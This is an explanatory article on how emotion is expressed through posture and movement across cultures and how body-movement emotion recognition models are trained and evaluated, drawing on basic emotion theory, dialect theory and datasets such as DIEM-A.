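# Cultural differences in emotional expression and the training of emotion models on body movement

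## How emotion is expressed in movement and how a model learns to read it

People express emotion with posture, gesture and movement as well as with the face and the voice. An emotional expression is a visible or audible display that a person produces while feeling an emotion, or that others take as a sign of one. For example, a person who lowers their head and holds their hands together in front of their body may be ashamed. The same pose can also convey thanks, or respect for somebody senior, and the person may then not be feeling any particular emotion. Onlookers usually interpret the pose from the situation and what they know of local manners, so someone who grew up elsewhere may interpret it differently.

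Machine-learning models that assign emotion labels or ratings to recordings of people, called affect models, have to resolve the same ambiguity, often with less information. Some receive only body movement. Affect models learn from recordings of particular performers, labeled by particular people, so their usefulness for everyone else depends on how far bodily expressions mean the same thing across cultures. Some psychologists hold that all cultures share these expressions, others that a common core has local variants, and others that observers learn what movements mean.

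### Felt, shown, intended and perceived emotion

Suppose a researcher asks an actor to express gratitude and films the actor making that bow. Gratitude is the intended label, though the actor may feel only nervous. The bow is what the actor shows, and display rules (social norms about when and how strongly people may show an emotion) may make it deeper or shallower than the feeling alone would. An observer then watches the film and writes down "shame", which is the perceived label. The felt emotion, the displayed emotion, the intended label and the perceived label can all differ, and a model can learn only the ones that somebody recorded.

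For body movement, the training label is very often the emotion that the performer intended to show. The survey *Affective Body Expression Perception and Recognition* (Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze, 2013) found that many recognition systems took the actors' labels as the truth. Teams in the MMAC Challenge, a 2026 contest on recognising emotion from body movement, must likewise predict the emotion that the performer "intended to portray" (*Challenge Description*). Elsewhere in the field, labels more often record the emotion that observers perceive. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) gives practical reasons for this. It is easier to hire people to watch videos than to collect reports from the people in them, and a researcher can hire several watchers per clip to even out their individual judgements. A few datasets keep these kinds of label separate. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*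 (2026) describes one, made of social media posts, with labels for what the author felt, what the author expressed and what a reader took the author to feel.

The clearest measurements of how far observers' labels differ from what people feel come from voice and words rather than the body. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used recordings of English monologues whose speakers had rated their own state right after talking. The ratings covered activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement between speakers and observers was about 0.3 for valence and slightly below zero for activation. A speech model trained on observers' labels of other recordings reached 0.48 when it predicted observers' activation ratings of these monologues, but 0.03 when it predicted the speakers'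 own. Agreement on valence was much higher when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally. Agreement was also higher in a second set of recordings, but those speakers were acting and rated themselves after watching the footage, so they were partly judging themselves as observers.

Self-reports are also an imperfect measure of emotion. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) describes a comparison by Yang and colleagues of intended, self-assessed and observed labels, in which the self-assessed labels were the hardest to predict. People interpret their own states, and do so inconsistently. Even so, a model that predicts observers' labels well may have learned very little about feelings.

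### Posture and kinematics

Posture, or form, is how the body is arranged at a given moment, including how far the head is bent, whether the trunk leans, and how high and wide the arms are. Kinematics describes the speed, acceleration, smoothness and extent of changes in that arrangement. Observers use both to recognise emotion. Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze describe an experiment by Atkinson and colleagues in which motion could be enough for people to recognise basic emotions. Accuracy fell markedly, however, when the experimenters disrupted the form by turning the clips upside down and playing them backwards.

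*Emotion Recognition from Skeleton Data* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the features that studies commonly link to four emotions. The table condenses these lists.

| Emotion | Posture and gesture | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Chest expanded, head erect, fists clenched; striking or pointing | Fast, long strides, heavy footfalls, vigorous arm swing |
| Fear | Limbs crossed or drawn in, muscles tense, head low between the shoulders; sometimes a motionless crouch | Quick short steps, slow progress, jittery |
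| Sadness | Shoulders bowed, trunk forward, head low; slow hands, often touching the face | Slow, short strides, little arm swing, slouched |
| Joy | Upright and open, arms and legs in motion; jumping or clapping | Fast, long springy steps, large arm swing |

The movements that express different emotions overlap a good deal. Anger and joy both involve large, fast movements, though in a study of musicians happy playing was fluent and angry playing was jerky. Sadness and shame both involve slow, low-energy movements, though shame seems to add a step backwards. In work by the psychologist Harald Wallbott, actors crossed their arms in front of the body for both pride and disgust, but bent their heads back for pride and forward for disgust. Joyful people raise their arms in several studies but let them hang in a study of walking, presumably because walking leaves less freedom to move them. A lowered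 head is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the rest of the body is doing and what activity the person is engaged in.

People can also express the same emotion through different movements. Dael, Mortillaro and Scherer (2012), in *Emotion Expression in Body Action and Posture*, coded the movements of 10 professional actors who portrayed 12 emotions. A few emotions had one typical pattern, but the actors expressed most emotions in several ways. How people move when they express an emotion is a separate question from how observers interpret the movement. For example, everyone might recognise a posture as fear even if frightened people seldom adopt it. Most of the research behind the table uses acted expressions, so it is better evidence of how people portray these emotions than of how they behave when they feel them.

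### From a recording to a predicted emotion

The contest's data come from DIEM-A, a database that Cheng, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built in the usual way and describe in *Asian Emotional Body Movement Database*. The researchers recruited 97 professional performers in Japan and Taiwan and gave them definitions of 12 emotions. Shame, for instance, was defined as self-esteem shaken by an error for which one feels responsible. The performers made up three scenarios for each emotion and acted each scenario at low, medium and high intensity, mostly in takes of 3 to 10 seconds.

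The performers were recorded with motion capture, which tracks the positions of markers or joints on a moving body in three dimensions. Nearly all of them wore suits with 57 reflective markers, which twelve cameras around the room followed. This method is precise but expensive. Lu and colleagues list cheaper methods, which use motion sensors strapped to the limbs, depth cameras, or ordinary video from which software estimates joint positions.

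Software then turns the markers into skeleton data, which records the positions or rotations of the body's joints over time. In the contest, a skeleton has 24 joints, and each arm ends at the hand, without fingers. The data leaves out clothing, objects, the room and any other person, including anyone the performer might have been bowing to.

In DIEM-A, each recording's label is the emotion given in the performer's instructions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the expressions are posed rather than spontaneous, and they plan to ask performers to return and label their own recordings freely.

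A network that learns to recognise emotion from movement usually treats the body as a graph, in which each joint is a node and each anatomical connection between joints is an edge. *Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Arzate Cruz, Gkikas and Asadi, 2026) describes the standard version, which takes a clip of 64 frames with a few numbers per joint in each frame. Each layer mixes every joint's numbers first with those of its neighbours in the skeleton, then with the same joint's numbers in nearby frames. One layer lets the elbow's numbers affect the hand's. After ten layers, the head's numbers also reflect the hands' movements, so the network can respond to combinations such as a bent head with joined hands. The network then averages over joints and frames and produces one score per emotion. Training adjusts the mixing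 weights over thousands of clips until the labelled emotion tends to get the highest score.

This procedure does not specify which aspects of movement matter, but engineers can make some of them easier for the network to find. In *Learning Emotion from Motion*, Suzuki, Wei and colleagues (2026) supplied joint positions, the displacements between connected joints, velocities and accelerations as four separate streams. Removing velocity cut the model's score from 32% to 21%, and removing the displacements, which capture posture, cut it by about as much. So the model, like human observers, used both form and kinematics. The exact sizes of such drops may be misleading, however. When Arzate Cruz and colleagues blanked any one region of the body in the input to a trained model, even the head alone, performance fell almost to chance, probably because the model had never been trained on bodies with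 a part missing. The errors of Suzuki and colleagues' final system are easier to interpret. It classified 19% of guilt clips as sadness and 18% of pride clips as gratitude.

Multimodal models combine movement with other channels, such as the face, the voice and words. An engineer can feed all the channels into one network, or train a separate network for each and average their outputs. Engineers combine channels because they carry different information. In El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues, sound was far better than text for predicting observers' ratings of how activated a speaker was, and text was better for predicting valence.

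Context can also help, but its benefit is easy to overrate. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, asked onlookers to describe the emotions they saw in 36 clips of people doing craft work with a robot's help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model that describes whole scenes, came closer to the onlookers' wording than an older type of system that combined a facial-expression classifier with an object detector (similarity of 0.86 against 0.77). The classifier-based system tended to find negative emotion in people whom onlookers called focused or content. But when the researchers limited Gemini to a single emotion word, it scored 0.808 against the face classifier's 0.799, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of Gemini's advantage therefore seems to have come from describing the scene. These scores measure agreement with onlookers, so they don't show how well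 either system identified what the workers felt.

DIEM-A has few channels besides body movement. The performers wore masks because of the pandemic, so their faces are unusable, and the main addition is the text of each scenario. In *Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) trained a model to match movements to these texts, but performance fell by 1.4 percentage points.

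### Chance, macro-F1 and unfamiliar performers

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the performances. They converted clips of six Taiwanese performers into point-light displays, which show only dots on the body, so that viewers judge movement without seeing the face or clothing. In a forced-choice test, 39 students in Taiwan and Hong Kong had to pick one of eight listed answers. They were right 43.3% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

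An answer counted as "right" if it matched the intended label, so when the students called a fifth of the surprise clips fear, the mistake may have been theirs or the performers'. Accuracy also varied enormously around the average. For anger, 97.4% of answers were correct when the performer imagined seeing someone bullied, and 1.3% when another imagined somebody cutting into a queue. A score that far below chance cannot come from guessing; the students consistently saw something other than anger. Results also depend on which labels are available. The contest has twelve, which puts chance at 8.3%. They include shame and gratitude but not respect, so a model has to give a respectful bow some other label.

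Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be high even when a model does poorly on rare or difficult emotions. Researchers therefore also report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so that every emotion counts equally. An emotion's F1 score is twice the number of hits, divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses.

Suppose a model is tested on ten clips of shame and ten of gratitude, and it labels twelve clips as shame, eight of them correctly. Shame then has 8 hits, 4 false alarms and 2 misses, for an F1 of 16/22, or 73%. Gratitude has 6 hits, 2 false alarms and 4 misses, for an F1 of 12/18, or 67%. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 70%, and so is accuracy. Macro-F1 and accuracy diverge when a model neglects some emotions. With twelve equally common emotions, a model that always gives the same answer is right in 8.3% of cases. Its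 F1 is 2/13, or 15.4%, for that emotion and zero for the other eleven, so its macro-F1 is 1.28%. Arzate Cruz and colleagues got the same accuracy and macro-F1 when they blanked the torso, which suggests that their model was naming a single emotion for every clip.

A model that has seen a performer in training may recognise that person's habits instead of the emotion, so in a leave-performer-out test it is scored only on people absent from its training data. The contest organisers split the performers into ten groups, trained a standard graph network on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. The network reached 27.1% accuracy and 25.2% macro-F1. The organisers also held back 18 performers for the final ranking. Nishida and Ishiguro's winning entry, an average of eleven models, scored 37.2% macro-F1 on them.

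That is well above chance but far from reliable. It does not show that models are worse than people, because the students had eight options and different clips, and Nishida and Ishiguro note that no human score exists for the twelve-emotion task. The 18 held-back performers were also half Japanese and half Taiwanese, like the people in the training data. A leave-performer-out test measures how well a model works on new individuals, so a model can pass it and still fail in a third country.

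### What "culture" stands for in the studies

Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze quote the psychologist David Matsumoto's definition of culture as "a shared system of socially transmitted behavior" that guides people's ways of life. Hardly any studies of emotional movement measure such a system. Researchers usually use nationality, language or the group participants say they belong to as a proxy for culture.

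In DIEM-A, culture means Japan or Taiwan, where local agencies recruited the performers. For an earlier database, Tohoku University's *How Do Asians Express Emotions Through Body Movement* specifies Japanese people born and raised in Japan, which gives some information about upbringing. MultiMediate's *CfP* (2026) is the call for papers of a contest on estimating how engaged people are in an interaction. It describes its "diverse cultural backgrounds" by language, listing Japanese, Chinese, German, Arabic, Indonesian and French speakers, so Arabic speakers from Morocco and Iraq could count as one culture.

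Such categories are coarse partly because they pool people whose experience differs. In Tuminello and Davidson's study of American children, described by Kleinsmith and Bianchi-Berthouze, African American children who spent more time with European American children were better at reading that group's expressions. All the children lived in the same country, and the difference seems to have come from whom they spent time with.

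The categories also reflect any other differences between the recording locations. In DIEM-A, the Japanese performers were on average seven years older than the Taiwanese performers, and they had a capture area of 4.7 by 5.8 metres, compared with 2.5 by 3.7 metres in Taiwan. If the Japanese recordings contained wider movements, the reason might be culture or the larger capture area.

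## The view that bodily expressions of emotion are shared by all cultures

According to basic emotion theory, emotional expressions mean much the same thing whatever a person's nationality or upbringing. The theory treats emotions as distinct, brief states that evolved because they helped people deal with recurring problems, such as avoiding danger or caring for children. Each emotion involves a feeling, physiological changes and characteristic behaviour, some of which other people can see or hear. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, claim that these expressions tell others about a person's state or intentions, that other mammals have forerunners of them, and that they show "some degree of cross-cultural similarity". That wording allows for variation, and the theory can still be right about what an expression means if people in one country show the emotion less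 often or less strongly than people in another, for example because of display rules.

### How a display could evolve

This view goes back to Charles Darwin's 1872 book on emotional expression. *Universals and Cultural Variations in Emotional Expression* (Cordaro, 2014) explains Darwin's three principles. Some expressions are remnants of useful actions. An angry person clenches their jaw and fists, which would help in a fight because a clenched jaw takes a blow better than a loose one. Others arise because opposite states of mind produce opposite movements. A dog approaches an apparent stranger stiffly with its tail up, then relaxes its whole body when it recognizes its master. Pride and shame may be opposites of this kind, since proud people expand their bodies and ashamed people contract them. Darwin attributed the remaining expressions, such as twitching muscles, to the direct effects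 of an excited nervous system.

In *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, Tracy and Witkower (2026) describe how a useful action could become a means of communication. Biologists call chewing a cue because it shows that somebody is eating but did not evolve to communicate this, whereas a peacock's tail is a signal because it did evolve to communicate. On this account, most emotional expressions began as cues. Animals that could read each other's states did better, and over generations the movements became more exaggerated and easier to recognise. The pride expression may have been a signal from the start. Chimpanzees raise their arms and expand their bodies after defeating a rival, and the human display may descend from something similar.

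There is better evidence that pride works as a signal than that it prepares the body for action. Tracy and Witkower describe experiments in which people had a financial incentive to answer difficult trivia questions correctly. Participants copied another group member's answers more often when that person displayed pride than when the person looked neutral, ashamed or happy. By contrast, attempts to replicate a finding that proud poses raise testosterone have mostly failed, and no evidence supports the suggestion that an expanded chest helps by increasing lung capacity. But a signal can be useful without being innate, as when drivers learn to stop for a raised hand. The argument for universality therefore relies heavily on evidence from people who had little or no opportunity to learn the displays from others.

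### From the face to the whole body

The best-known early evidence concerned only the face. In the 1960s the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen studied a preliterate group in New Guinea. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, they asked people to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the New Guineans reliably recognised expressions that Americans had posed.

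Ekman and Friesen suggested at the time that the face shows which emotion a person feels, while the body mainly shows how intense it is. If that were right, a model that receives only skeleton data might distinguish calm people from agitated ones, but it would struggle to distinguish fear from anger.

Researchers became more optimistic about the body when they studied emotions other than the six in Ekman and Friesen's photographs (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise). Pride was especially important. Its typical display is an expanded, upright posture with the head tilted back about 20 degrees, a small smile, and either arms raised with clenched fists or hands on hips. Educated North Americans recognise it 80 to 90% of the time, about as often as they recognise anger or sadness, but they need to see the posture or at least the lifted head. Others tested the body's contribution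 to the original six. Witkower, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Face Value*, note that people in several industrialised populations reliably use the body to express and recognise anger, fear and sadness, and report that the Mayangna, an isolated society in Nicaragua, also recognise these expressions. The students who judged Cheng and colleagues' point-light displays also did far better than chance, although they saw no faces.

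### Displays by people who had never seen one

The most striking evidence about how people move comes from judo. In *The spontaneous expression of pride and shame*, Tracy and Matsumoto (2008) compared close-up photographs of winners and losers from 36 nations, taken immediately after each match at the 2004 Olympic Games. Winners were much more likely than losers to show each behaviour in the pride display. This held for both men and women, and for athletes from countries as different as the United States, Estonia, China and Iran. When Tracy and Matsumoto repeated the comparison with blind athletes at the Paralympic Games, winners again showed several parts of the display more often than losers. The same was true in a small group of athletes blind from birth, who could not have copied the movements by sight.

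The results for shame were less uniform. Many losers slumped their shoulders and necks, as Yong (2008) describes in *Blind Olympic athletes show the universal nature of pride and shame*. But sighted athletes from highly individualistic cultures, mostly in North America and western Eurasia, did so less than other sighted athletes. Athletes blind from birth slumped in this way whatever their culture. Tracy and Matsumoto suggest that the response is innate and that some sighted athletes deliberately suppress it because their culture disapproves of it.

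These findings are hard to explain if people learn the displays only by watching others, but they don't rule out every kind of learning. A parent or coach can tell a blind child to hold their head up, or lift the child's arms after a win. The photographs show how athletes responded to winning and losing but don't establish what they felt. Someone who throws their arms up after a match could be proud, relieved or delighted, so the study links the movements to victory more securely than to pride. Some supporting evidence comes from the facial expressions of children, who had had less time to learn. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* compares ten blind and ten sighted children between six months and four years old, whose spontaneous facial expressions were similar in important ways.

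A study of gold medallists suggests that cultures can share an expression of emotion but differ in when they show it. Tracy and Witkower report that Chinese and American athletes showed about the same amount of pride after beating foreigners. After beating compatriots in national competitions, the Chinese athletes showed less pride than the Americans. Since the difference depended on whom they had beaten, it probably came from norms about displaying pride rather than a general tendency to feel less of it.

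### Recognition in other cultures

Even if winners everywhere raise their arms, observers in different cultures might interpret the movement differently. To test this, Tracy and her colleagues showed pride displays to people in Burkina Faso and Fiji who had little contact with the outside world. The participants in Burkina Faso could not read and did not recognise photographs of Tom Cruise or Michael Jordan. The Fijians lived under strict rules of rank that discouraged showing pride. Both groups reliably recognised the display, although recognition rates for pride tend to be somewhat lower outside the West.

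Shame is harder to recognise than pride, even within one country. *Exploring Cultural Differences in the Recognition of the Self-Conscious Emotions* gives results for three groups living in the United States. Asian-born participants recognised pride 85% of the time, and European Americans 91%. For shame, the figures were only 26% and 53%. Guilt was also a possible answer, and some participants who understood the expression may have chosen it. Still, the theory evidently doesn't hold as well for every emotion as it does for pride.

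In *The recognition of 18 Facial-Bodily Expressions Across Nine Cultures* (2020), Cordaro, Sun and colleagues asked participants to read a short story about what had caused an emotion, then choose the matching photograph from four. The four photographs showed either all pleasant or all unpleasant emotions, so participants could not succeed just by telling good feelings from bad. They recognised all 18 expressions at rates well above chance.

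An earlier version of the experiment, run in ten cultures, also let participants answer "none of the above". Keltner and Cordaro (2015), in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, report that participants recognised most of the expressions more often than the 20% expected by chance, but recognised boredom, for example, more easily than interest. They acknowledge that forced choice exaggerates agreement.

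A bigger problem for affect models that use only movement is that the expressions in the photographs involve little of the body. Keltner and colleagues list the physical features of the 18 expressions in the ten-culture version. Eight of the descriptions mention the position of the head, and only two of those also mention the hands or trunk. Boredom has a slouch and a head resting on a hand, and embarrassment has a hand touching the face. The other ten expressions depend entirely on the face, so a model working from skeleton data could not tell them apart.

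Dance offers a test that relies more on the body and starts from a non-Western tradition. The *Natyasastra*, a Hindu text more than 2,000 years old, specifies how dancers should portray over 15 emotions. To portray wonder, a dancer should crouch still with the head tilted and a hand at the open mouth. According to *The expression of awe* (2026), Westerners readily identified this portrayal and could tell it from fear. But dancers train to make emotions easy to recognize, and they also use the face, so this result is weak evidence about everyday movement.

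### Movement without a body

If people share expectations about how emotions are expressed through movement, they might apply them to things that have no face or limbs. Sievers, Polansky and colleagues tested this in *Music and movement share a dynamic structure that supports universal expressions of emotion* (2013). They used a computer program that could produce either piano melodies or an animated bouncing ball. Participants adjusted five sliders to express anger, happiness, peacefulness, sadness and fear. For the ball, the sliders controlled how fast, how regularly and how high it bounced, whether it leaned forward or back, and how spiky its surface was. The same sliders controlled corresponding features of the music, such as tempo and dissonance.

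The researchers tested 50 American students and 85 Kreung people in L'ak, a remote Cambodian village. In each place, about half the participants worked with music and half with the ball. None of the villagers had used a computer, so the researchers gave them physical sliders with only three settings each.

For every emotion except anger, the villagers' settings for the bouncing ball were closest to the typical American settings for the same emotion. Even for anger, both groups chose fast, downward movement. Across music and movement, the emotion being expressed explained 23% of the variation in slider settings, while differences between the two populations in how they expressed each emotion explained 7%.

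Sievers and colleagues also report a more dramatic comparison, but it is hard to interpret. They treated each group's average settings as a point in a space with 25 dimensions (five sliders for each of five emotions). The two points were 4.24 apart, compared with an average of 8.11 for random pairs, and fewer than 30 of a million random pairs were as close. However, the paper gives each dimension a range of 0 to 2, and random points in a space of that size are only about 4.1 apart on average. An average of 8.11 requires a range of 4. Unless the participants' settings were also on that wider scale, the two groups were no closer than expected by chance. The comparison for individual emotions is more convincing, but it supports only the narrow conclusion that people in two very different places associate similar speeds and directions of movement with several emotions. Because the experiment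 used a ball rather than a human body, it provides almost no evidence about postures such as crossed arms or bowing.

### Facial expressions in millions of videos

Experiments on posed expressions do not show whether people produce the same expressions in ordinary life. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in millions of videos from around the world, and tested which situations they occurred in. According to Neuroscience News' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Common to Emotional Situations Worldwide*, expressions that the software classed as awe tended to appear at fireworks displays, contentment at weddings, and pain during weightlifting. The article reports an overlap of about 70% between cultures.

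One objection is that the software was trained on judgments from a single culture about what each expression meant. It might correctly detect similar facial movements at weddings in two countries, but that wouldn't show that people in both countries see contentment in them. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Cowen and Keltner co-wrote, raises this problem. It adds that such software captured less than half of the variation in facial expression even in the culture that supplied its training ratings.

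Brooks and colleagues tried to solve the problem by collecting labels separately in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. They showed 5,833 people samples from a set of 4,659 photographs of facial expressions. Participants photographed themselves copying each expression and rated its meaning using 48 terms in their own language or, in India and South Africa, in English. This produced 423,193 new photographs, in which people of many ages and appearances made each expression. They then trained a neural network to predict the average ratings from the new photographs, with separate outputs for each country. The network had no information linking "joy" in one country to "joy" in another, so any match had to come from how people had used the words.

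The network identified 28 distinct kinds of expression, with strong evidence that 21 of them are universal. For 12 English terms, including anger, fear, sadness and triumph, the closest translations matched the same facial movements in all six countries. These matches are a good answer to the objection about labels, but they don't establish that the expressions are innate, because people with webcams could have learned the same associations from films and social media. Several of the authors work at Hume AI, a company that develops models of emotional expression and would benefit if such models worked everywhere.

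The study also measured what expressions convey to observers, so it doesn't show how well they reflect feelings. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) filmed 45,231 reactions to short videos and asked people what they had felt. Averaged over everyone who watched a video, facial expressions predicted reported feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. But individual reactions varied so much that one person's reaction captured only 14.5% of the variation in average expression in the United States, and 3.1% in Japan.

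Many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries but accompanied similar feelings, roughly as basic emotion theory would predict. But only 61 participants were Japanese, and all participants were instructed to use their faces expressively. The labelling problem also remained. Simply Psychology's summary of the study, *How Emotion Is Experienced And Expressed In Multiple Cultures*, lists the English-based annotations of facial expressions as a limitation. All of this large-scale evidence concerns the face, so it supports the theory's claims about the body only by analogy.

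### One model and one set of labels

If all cultures share bodily expressions of emotion, as basic emotion theory holds, engineers can train one emotion model for everyone, with one set of labels. They could pool recordings from every country, and a clip of a proud Brazilian would help the model recognise pride in Japan. Cultures might still differ in how often people make each movement, even if the movements mean the same thing everywhere. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, and the main remedy is to collect more data on movements that are rare in the existing recordings.

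Suppose a team trains a model on sighted American athletes who tend to suppress shame. The training data will contain few slumped shoulders, so the model may fail to recognize shame in athletes who show it openly. The team should add recordings of people who show it, and can keep the label "shame" for all of them. Similarly, if people in one country make smaller movements, the training data should include small movements as well as large ones.

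A single set of labels would still need careful translation. In the study by Brooks and colleagues, the closest Amharic word to "awe" was used for expressions that people elsewhere called negative surprise. An engineer who merged the two labels would create a disagreement about meaning that came only from the translation.

Engineers can also test the theory. It predicts that a model trained on performers from Japan and Taiwan should work nearly as well on performers from a third country, if the recording conditions are similar and the training data covers the new performers' movements. If accuracy falls sharply under those conditions, the new performers may be expressing the same emotions through different movements, or using the same movements to mean different things.

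## The view that expression has a common core and local variants

According to dialect theory, people everywhere express emotions in mostly the same way, with small differences in form between groups. Outsiders can therefore recognise most of a group's expressions, but they make more mistakes than its members do. Similarly, a Scot and a Texan can usually understand each other's English, but each will mishear the other more often than a neighbour would. The American psychologists Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady developed the theory in the early 2000s from an older comparison between emotional expression and language. It is a compromise between the idea that all cultures share emotional expressions and the idea that each culture has its own.

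Local differences in expression cause more confusion for some emotions than for others. In *Toward a Dialect Theory*, Elfenbein, Beaupré and colleagues (2007) mention a French speaker who puzzled listeners by saying she had knitted her sweater on the "sheep". She meant "ship", and the slip mattered only because the two English words sound so similar. Facial expressions of fear and surprise are also similar. People often confuse them within one culture, and in *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Emotion Recognition*, Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2002) found more such confusion when Americans, Indians and Japanese judged one another. No other facial expression closely resembles happiness, so an unfamiliar kind of smile still looks happy. If the body works the same way, local differences should matter most for emotions with similar movements, such as sadness and shame.

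### The 2002 meta-analysis

In *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), Elfenbein and Ambady combined 97 studies of how well people recognise emotions within and across cultures. People recognised emotions more often than chance would predict, and accuracy was 43.2% even for contempt, the hardest emotion to recognise. But accuracy averaged 9.3 percentage points higher when the observer and the person expressing the emotion came from the same national, ethnic or regional group, a difference called the in-group advantage. This advantage was smaller between groups that lived in the same country, lived close together or telephoned each other more. Minority group members also judged the majority's emotions more accurately than majority members judged theirs, perhaps because minorities see more of the majority's expressions.

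The figure of 9.3 points is probably too high, because most of the studies could not separate an in-group advantage from general skill at the test. Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, pointed out that 66 of them showed a single set of expressions to several groups. If Americans beat Japanese observers at judging American faces, they may know American expressions better, or they may be better at judging faces in general. Only a balanced design, in which both groups judge both sets of faces, can distinguish these explanations, and 21 studies had one.

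Matsumoto's own results for anger show how an unbalanced study can mislead. American observers recognised anger more often than Japanese observers did on both Caucasian faces (89% against 75%) and Japanese faces (85% against 61%). If the study had used only Caucasian faces, the Americans' 14-point lead would have looked like an in-group advantage.

When Matsumoto kept only the samples from balanced studies, the average advantage fell to 3.0 points. Matsumoto called this negligible. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from about −2 to 9 points, so the balanced studies could not rule out either no advantage or one nearly as large as the original estimate.

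There was even less evidence about the body. Matsumoto lists the material used in 16 of the balanced studies: eight used photographs of faces, four used voices, three combined voice with video, and one used silent video. None tested the body on its own. Laukka and Elfenbein, in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, later combined 37 studies and again found an in-group advantage, but those studies covered only the voice.

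### Expressions posed in Quebec and Gabon

These studies inferred dialects from observers' mistakes, but Elfenbein and colleagues measured the expressions themselves, though still mainly on the face. They asked 30 students in Quebec and 30 in Gabon to pose ten emotions. All had spoken French since early childhood, so the researchers could give both groups the same emotion words and dictionary definitions. The students could practise in front of a mirror, and signalled when they had an expression that their friends would easily understand. A trained coder then recorded the facial muscles and head movements in each pose.

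The two groups' expressions were broadly alike, with an average correlation of 0.87 between the movements they used. But for seven of the ten emotions, a statistical model could identify a student's group from the pose more often than chance. To express serenity, 28 of the 30 Quebec students smiled, while only 5 of the Gabonese students did; the Gabonese students mostly just relaxed their faces. For contempt, Quebec students were more likely to frown and Gabonese students to raise the upper lip.

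Some of the differences involved the head, so they could also show up in skeleton data. For sadness, 13 Gabonese students tilted their heads to the right and nobody in Quebec did. For shame, 19 Gabonese students lowered their heads, compared with 10 in Quebec. For contempt, five students raised their heads, all in Quebec, and six lowered them, all in Gabon. These numbers are small, and the coder worked from the moment when each expression peaked, so they are weak evidence of how the students moved.

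Next, 40 other students in each place judged photographs of the poses, choosing from the ten emotions. On the Quebec photographs, judges from Quebec were right 46% of the time and judges from Gabon 36%. On the Gabonese photographs, both groups were right 39% of the time. The in-group advantage, which is the local judges' lead averaged over the two sets, was therefore five points.

As the theory predicts, the advantage was generally larger for emotions that the two groups had posed more differently. It averaged about seven points for the five emotions with the clearest differences and three points for the other five. But disgust had an advantage of ten points although the groups' poses did not reliably differ, and happiness had no advantage although the poses did differ. The advantage was only five points for sadness and two for shame, where the head was part of the difference.

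The students may also have had slightly different emotions in mind. *Where do emotional dialects come from*, a follow-up by Hess, Thibault and Levesque, found that the differences between the poses matched differences in how people in Quebec and Gabon appraise the emotions, meaning how pleasant each one is and how much control they associate with it. This partly answers a complaint by Matsumoto and Hwang (2017) that researchers often attribute group differences to culture without evidence that anything cultural caused them. It also creates a problem for engineers, because if *mépris* (contempt) means something slightly different in the two places, pooling clips under that label mixes two emotions, even without any translation.

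### Dialects and display rules

People in two places have different dialects if they make different movements when they express the same emotion freely. A display rule changes how much of the usual movement people show, or makes them replace one expression with another, as when a boy who has learned not to cry smiles instead.

*A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion* (Matsumoto and Wilson, 2022) describes the best-known evidence for display rules, a 1972 experiment by Wallace Friesen. American and Japanese participants watched stressful films, including one of sinus surgery. The two groups' faces showed disgust, fear, sadness and anger in similar ways when they watched alone, but less similarly when an experimenter was present. A dialect should not depend on who else is in the room, so a display rule explains the difference better. In *Cultural Differences in Emotional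 Expressions and Body Language*, de Gelder and Huis In 'T Veld (2016) expect such norms to affect everyday expressions too. The Chinese athletes who showed less pride after beating compatriots may be an example involving the whole body.

The two kinds of difference need different corrections in an affect model. If a display rule only makes angry movements smaller or rarer, the remedy is to train on more varied data with the same label, as under basic emotion theory. Engineers could also measure each movement against the normal range for the person's country, and lower the model's prior probability of anger where visible anger is rarer.

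If angry people make hitting movements in one country but stand still and turn away in another, the model needs labelled examples of the local expression, because enlarging the turn won't make it look like hitting. If a person hides anger behind a convincing smile, neither enlarging movements nor adding local examples will help, because the recording may contain no trace of the anger.

### Other explanations for the in-group advantage

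Matsumoto's second objection was that if the two groups' expressions differ, a difference in accuracy might come from the expressions and not from how observers interpret them. Matsumoto argued that a fair test needs faces that use exactly the same muscles at the same intensity. Matsumoto's studies with such photographs found no in-group advantage among American and Japanese observers.

But Matsumoto and Paul Ekman had to sort through about 5,000 photographs to get 56 that matched. This selection would remove any dialect differences, so dialect theory also predicts that the in-group advantage would disappear. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Matsumoto was looking for a bias in observers, which should persist when the expressions are identical. Elfenbein and Ambady proposed that observers know their own group's expressions better, which makes no difference when everyone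 uses the same ones. Matsumoto acknowledged that standardising the faces might erase real differences, but noted that nobody had properly tested this.

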